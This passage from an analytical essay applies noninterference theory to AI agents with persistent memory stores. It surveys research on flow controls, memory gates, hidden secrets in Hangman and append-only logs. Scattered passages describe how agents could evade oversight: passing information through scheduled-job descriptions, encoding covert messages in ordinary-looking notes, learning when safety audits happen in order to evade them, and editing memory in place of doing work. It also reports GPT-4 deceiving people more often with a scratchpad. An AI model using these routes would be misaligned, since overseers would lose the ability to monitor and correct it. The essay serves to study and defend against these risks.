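Computer security has had a precise version of this test since Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea of noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it in terms of deletion. Let α be the full sequence of actions that users and programs take on a system, and let α − u be the same sequence without the actions of one party, u. Then u does not interfere with another party, v, if for every possible α

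what v sees after α = what v sees after α − u

Let u be Monday's session and v be Thursday's. The unstated premise under the first four claims is then that Monday's session does not interfere with Thursday's. (Because models sample their output, the comparison has to use the same random draws on both sides.)

Nobody can check every possible sequence, so Rushby also proves a theorem about permissions. It treats the system as a set of named storage locations and lists which of them each party can observe and which it can alter. A policy states who may influence whom. The system obeys the policy if two conditions hold:

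1. Whenever u can alter a location that v can observe, the policy allows u to influence v.
2. Whenever the policy allows u to influence v, v can observe everything that u can observe.

Condition 1 compares the two lists, and condition 2 covers intermediaries. Suppose Monday's session can write to a file that a scheduled job reads, and the job can write to a file that Thursday's session reads. The job can influence Thursday's session, so under condition 2 the first file counts as something Thursday's session can observe. Monday's session can alter that file, so condition 1 requires the policy to allow Monday's session to influence Thursday's. If the operator's policy forbids that influence, the system fails the test.

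The theorem can show that sessions are isolated, but not that one has influenced another, because a call's output might not depend on what the call reads.

It also assumes that the software enforcing the permissions works as described. Rushby gives an example of how that can fail, from an earlier security model by Bell and La Padula. The model controlled access to everything it defined as an object, but that definition left out its own table of permissions. Two of its rules allowed information to leak through that kind of internal data. An agent's harness has similar internal data, such as file names, search indexes and lists of scheduled jobs. An agent that can schedule a job and write its description can use the description to pass information to a later session.

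The formula also does not detect information that users carry between sessions. It deletes Monday's session but leaves everyone else's actions unchanged. If a user reads Monday's answer and types part of it into Thursday's session, the typing stays in the sequence, so the formula shows no interference. An analyst has to model the user as part of the system to find that path.

### A deployment with five stores

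Suppose a software company runs a support agent that starts a new session for each customer message. The deployment has five stores.

| Store | What writes to it | What reads it later | Path between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox folder | The agent | Nothing, because the operator destroys it after each session | None |
| Memory folder | The agent | Every new session | Direct |
| Ticket system | The agent and customers | Later sessions with the same customer | Direct |
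| Transcript log | The harness | A weekly job | Through the job |
| Product manual | Staff and the weekly job | Every new session | From the log, through the job |

A company that turns off its agent's memory folder can't accurately call the agent stateless if it can still read old support tickets. When a customer writes again on Thursday, the agent can open the old ticket and read what it told the customer on Monday. The company can at least keep this information within that customer's account. In tests of a similar problem described in the survey, three measures each stopped one user's entries from reaching another: keeping a separate store for each user, filtering entries by owner, and checking the owner before the text reached the model.

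The path through the log is worse because it reaches every customer. The agent can't read the log or change the manual, so someone reviewing its permissions would find nothing wrong. But each week the job uses a model to summarize the transcripts and adds a page on common problems to the manual. If the agent invents a bad workaround one week, every session may start with it the next week.

The company could limit the path to four bits a week by letting the job pick only the week's most common problem from a fixed list of 16. A bad workaround would no longer fit in four bits, though that is still more than nightly needed for its count.

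Cutting the ticket path completely would be much harder. The company could hide the agent's old replies from new sessions, but customers quote those replies when they write back. The company could remove that path only by stopping the agent from reading customers' messages.

### Letting information through a check

Most useful agents, like the support agent, need information from earlier sessions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) measured the downsides strict flow rules can have. In its example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday asks the agent to pay it. An attacker may have changed the account number on the invoice.

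Their system makes the model write a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The planning model sees descriptions of stored items but not their contents. Each item is labeled by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and flow checks reject any plan in which an untrusted value would control a sensitive action. On tasks that span several requests, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded. But turning on the flow checks reduced ordinary task success from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside information, such as the account number on an invoice to be paid.

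An alternative is to allow the flow but force it through a check. Rushby discusses an encryption device in which the body of a message must pass through the encryption unit, while the address bypasses it. Ordinary noninterference would forbid the input from influencing the output at all. Haigh and Young's revised definition deletes an action only if no permitted intermediary passes on its influence. In the support agent's case, the intermediary could be an employee who approves each change to the manual.

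*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agent memory. Its harness shows the agent opaque labels in place of text from web pages, files and tools. A person or another model must give approval before the agent can read that text or use it in a sensitive action. The approver sees the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

The researchers prove that hidden text can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. If two runs have the same starting history, user inputs and random draws but different untrusted text in memory, the agent behaves identically in both as long as the gate displays the same things and records the same decisions. The proof assistant Lean has checked the core of the proof for the single-user case. The researchers also observed no successful attacks on a benchmark where attackers plant text in one session to take effect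 in a later one, even when the agent's own model did the verifying.

The theorem requires the harness to label sources correctly, keep stored text unchanged and display it faithfully. It doesn't require the reviewer to be right, so approved text counts as trusted even if it is false. An approval for one tool also remains valid for later calls to that tool, whatever their purpose. The two runs the theorem compares begin with the same protected history, so the result limits what outside text can do to an agent, but not what the agent carries forward in that history.

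### The five claims for a whole system

| Original claim | What a writable store does to it | Surviving form | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model that forgets cannot pursue long projects or care about later outcomes | The store can keep a project's record, and an aim can come from the weights or instructions | A project that needs a record cannot continue where no path carries the record | A list of paths, and an account of what training, release decisions and instructions favour |
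| 2. Behaviour in tests carries over to deployment | Inputs come to depend on earlier sessions | Results carry over to inputs like those tested, including stored material | Long runs of sessions on one store, and tests on copies of the live store |
| 3. A reset returns the system to a known condition | Restoring the model leaves the store as it was | A reset restores the parts that the operator saved | A copy known to be good, and a record of what has changed outside it |
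| 4. Instances cannot coordinate or pass on plans | The store can carry messages | Instances cannot send messages along a path that the operator has cut, and people will probably notice a large, strange plan on a path they watch | A list of paths, measured detection rates, and tests of how well the model can hide information |
| 5. People can read whatever is carried over | Some stored state is unreadable, and there may be too much of the rest | People can read stored plain text if the system keeps it and somebody checks | A complete record of inputs, and tests of whether reviewers catch planted notes |

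Claim 3 is the easiest to repair, because an operator can name the part, save it and test the restoration. The part of Claim 1 about later outcomes doesn't survive in any form that relies on forgetting.

Claim 2 faces a further problem because an agent can also learn about its tests from a store. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, points out that an agent with a record of its past could learn when safety audits happen and what they contain, and so evade them. Testers who run long sequences of sessions would have to keep information about the tests out of the store.

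The surviving form of Claim 4 holds only if Claim 5 is true in practice, because it relies on people noticing what passes along open paths.

### State that people can read

The best defence of stateless models is that they keep state where people can read and change it. An operator can open a file, correct a sentence or delete the whole thing. DeChant contrasts this with information in the weights, which researchers still can't remove reliably and can sometimes recover after apparently deleting it.

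DeChant also argues that an agent's own history is the easiest kind of information to keep from it. An agent with internet access can look up most facts about the world, but few websites describe what that particular agent has done. The argument is good when applied to a household robot, but weaker for a coding agent, whose history is in the repository it works on. It failed for Bing's chatbot once users had published its conversations.

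*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a model could hide from people who can see everything that passes between its calls. It uses the game in which a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. The paper proves that an agent whose only memory is the public conversation cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves its secret undetermined and that all its answers fit one fixed secret.

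One of their examples shows why. In November 2025, Gemini began a game with six blanks, and the summary of its reasoning gave the word as "GALAXY". The player asked whether there was an A. The product had discarded the earlier reasoning, so the new call received only the blanks and the question. Gemini's reasoning now gave the word as "JUNGLE", and it answered that there was no A.

The general proof has the same structure:

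1. Suppose two words, s and s′, both fit the conversation so far.
2. Some guess requires a different answer for s than for s′.
3. The agent's input is the same whichever word it chose earlier, so the probabilities of its possible answers are also the same.
4. Those probabilities cannot make the right answer certain for both words.

Baldelli and colleagues split each game into several copies after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A consistent model should confirm the revealed word and reject the others. They also ran a medical version in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. The table gives the range across four open-weight models, with 50 runs for each model and task.

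| Memory | Consistent in Hangman | Consistent in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four existing memory products and research systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Private notes, which the model decides when to update | 6–92% | 10–68% |
| Private notes, which a separate step rewrites after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems did badly because they mostly saved what was already in the conversation, such as the letters guessed, and the secret never appeared there. Private notes helped a great deal in Hangman, but one model still scored only 18% on diagnosis, so having somewhere to write was not always enough.

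These results support the readable-state defence. A model that forms a plan during one call has to store it somewhere for the next call to continue it. DeChant similarly argues that an agent that misleads people over a long period has to keep track of both what it did and what it said it did. In an experiment DeChant cites, GPT-4 deceived people in a simulation about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning.

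The theorem, however, applies only when the secret could have been different given the same conversation. A host that always chose "planet" could play perfectly with no memory, because the word would come from the weights. The models did have favourite words, and GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" most often. But with only the public conversation, it was consistent in just 12% of its Hangman games, so its preference was too weak to serve as a fixed secret. A plan that every instance would arrive at independently could still persist across calls without being written down.

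The proof also assumes that the conversation looks the same whichever word the host picked. If the model chose its public wording according to a code, a later call could recover the word from text that looks ordinary to everyone else. Salem and colleagues have shown that people can get models to carry information this way.

Finally, it matters who can't read the notes. In these experiments, the notes were hidden only from the player. They were short plain text, typically under 100 tokens, with entries such as the secret word and the number of lives left. Anyone running the system could have read them, unlike the encrypted items in OpenAI's compaction service.

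### Reading in practice

Even plain text is useful only if somebody reads it, and agents write a lot. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system built to keep a full record of one agent's work. In 23 days, the agent produced 24,035 entries in its main log and 41.3 megabytes of stored text. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 460 hours to read it all, or more than eleven working weeks. Much of it is routine data that nobody would read in full, so an operator would have to search it, sample it or have another model read it. But a search finds only what the operator thinks to look for, and text that misleads one model may also mislead the model checking it.

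Reviewers can also understand a note correctly and still not foresee what the AI will do with it. In an example from DeChant, a household robot sees its owner go to a neighbour's apartment to borrow sugar. Later, when the owner asks it to bake cookies, the robot enters the apartment and takes some sugar, because it didn't understand that the neighbour had given permission. A written record of the first visit would be accurate and look harmless, so a reviewer would have to test how the robot uses the record to find the problem.

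Covert content is even harder to detect, because the reviewer sees a complete and sensible note that also has a hidden meaning. Rewriting notes into a fixed format before the next session loads them would remove many possible codes, but a model could still encode a message by choosing which facts to include.

### Whether agents should edit their own memories

DeChant proposes four principles for agent memory:

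1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. The memories should be in a form that people can separate from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them.

Products that store memory as text files mostly satisfy the first three, but the fourth conflicts with how agents now work. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation states that Claude can "create, read, update, and delete files that persist between sessions". DeChant would not let an agent add, delete or change memories once the system has recorded them, partly because an agent might be rewarded for performance that it reports from memory, and changing the memory could then be easier than doing the work.

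DeChant's fourth principle is sound for the kind of memory he had in mind, a record of events like a flight recorder's. Today's memory files are more like a notebook. They are useful because the agent chooses what to keep, and an agent that could never revise its notes would go on using an old deadline after it had changed. The experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest a middle course, since their agents learned better when they could choose which observations to save but not what was recorded about them.

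The principle that users should be able to change an agent's memories also needs a limit. DeChant suggests that people could add memories as warnings or examples of what to do, and could give many agents the same set of memories to make them more predictable. But anyone who gains the same access can plant a false memory, which would reach every agent at once if they share the same set. DeChant acknowledges a tension between letting users change memories and keeping the record intact.

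Keeping every version of a file serves much of the fourth principle's purpose. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each change to a memory in the company's hosted agent service creates a permanent version that people can use to audit or restore the contents. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* documentation adds that the service records who made each change. The agent can edit its notes but can't quietly erase the record of the edit. This helps people investigate afterwards, but it doesn't protect the next session, which may load the edited note before anybody has looked at it.

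Operators can prevent some edits by giving agents read-only access. Anthropic suggests doing this for a store shared across an organization and letting agents write to separate stores for individual users. But the technology site i-SCOOP reports that stores allow both reading and writing unless the operator chooses otherwise. It calls read-only access the safer default for agents that handle untrusted input.

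### An append-only record

Springdrift goes further in preserving the past. It has ten stores for records such as facts, tasks, emails and accounts of what happened. In normal operation, the software adds entries to these stores but doesn't change or delete old ones. It works out the current state by going through the entries in order. By default, it also saves a copy of the agent's whole directory every five minutes, so an operator can compare two copies or restore an earlier one. Brady argues that people can't trust a long-lived agent, however capable, if they can't reconstruct its decisions.

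In one example, the logs show the steps of a 56-second task in order: the safety checks, the choice of model, six model calls and five tool calls, including two writes to memory. An investigator can follow these steps without access to the running agent.

An append-only store stops an agent from rewriting its history, but the agent can still add a false entry, and later sessions may act on the newest entry. Springdrift's agent writes facts to memory and can schedule its own future work, within hourly limits. Language models also write the accounts of what happened, and those accounts may be wrong even if nobody has altered them, so the records of model and tool calls are better evidence than the accounts.

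The deployment also showed that a log can have unintended gaps. In March 2026, the agent reported that a day of detailed records was missing, and Brady traced this to a fault in how the system saved them. In another case, helper agents could insert text into the main agent's input, where it was readable but appeared to come from the operator. That would undermine any safeguard that gives more weight to the operator's words than to other text, including a gate like the one in PerMIT.

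Brady presents the system as an illustration, not as proof that it works in general. The evidence comes from one agent with one operator, and Brady selected the episodes. The episodes are still useful examples of what can go wrong in a system designed for auditing, and the agent's reports helped find both faults.

An append-only record also conflicts with DeChant's second principle, that users should be able to delete memories. A customer may have good reason to want a medical detail deleted, while an investigator may need the entry that contains it. Anthropic's versions raise the same problem because, as i-SCOOP notes, they remain after the memory is deleted. Anthropic lets developers redact an old version separately, which protects the customer but may prevent an investigator from later finding out why the agent acted on that detail.
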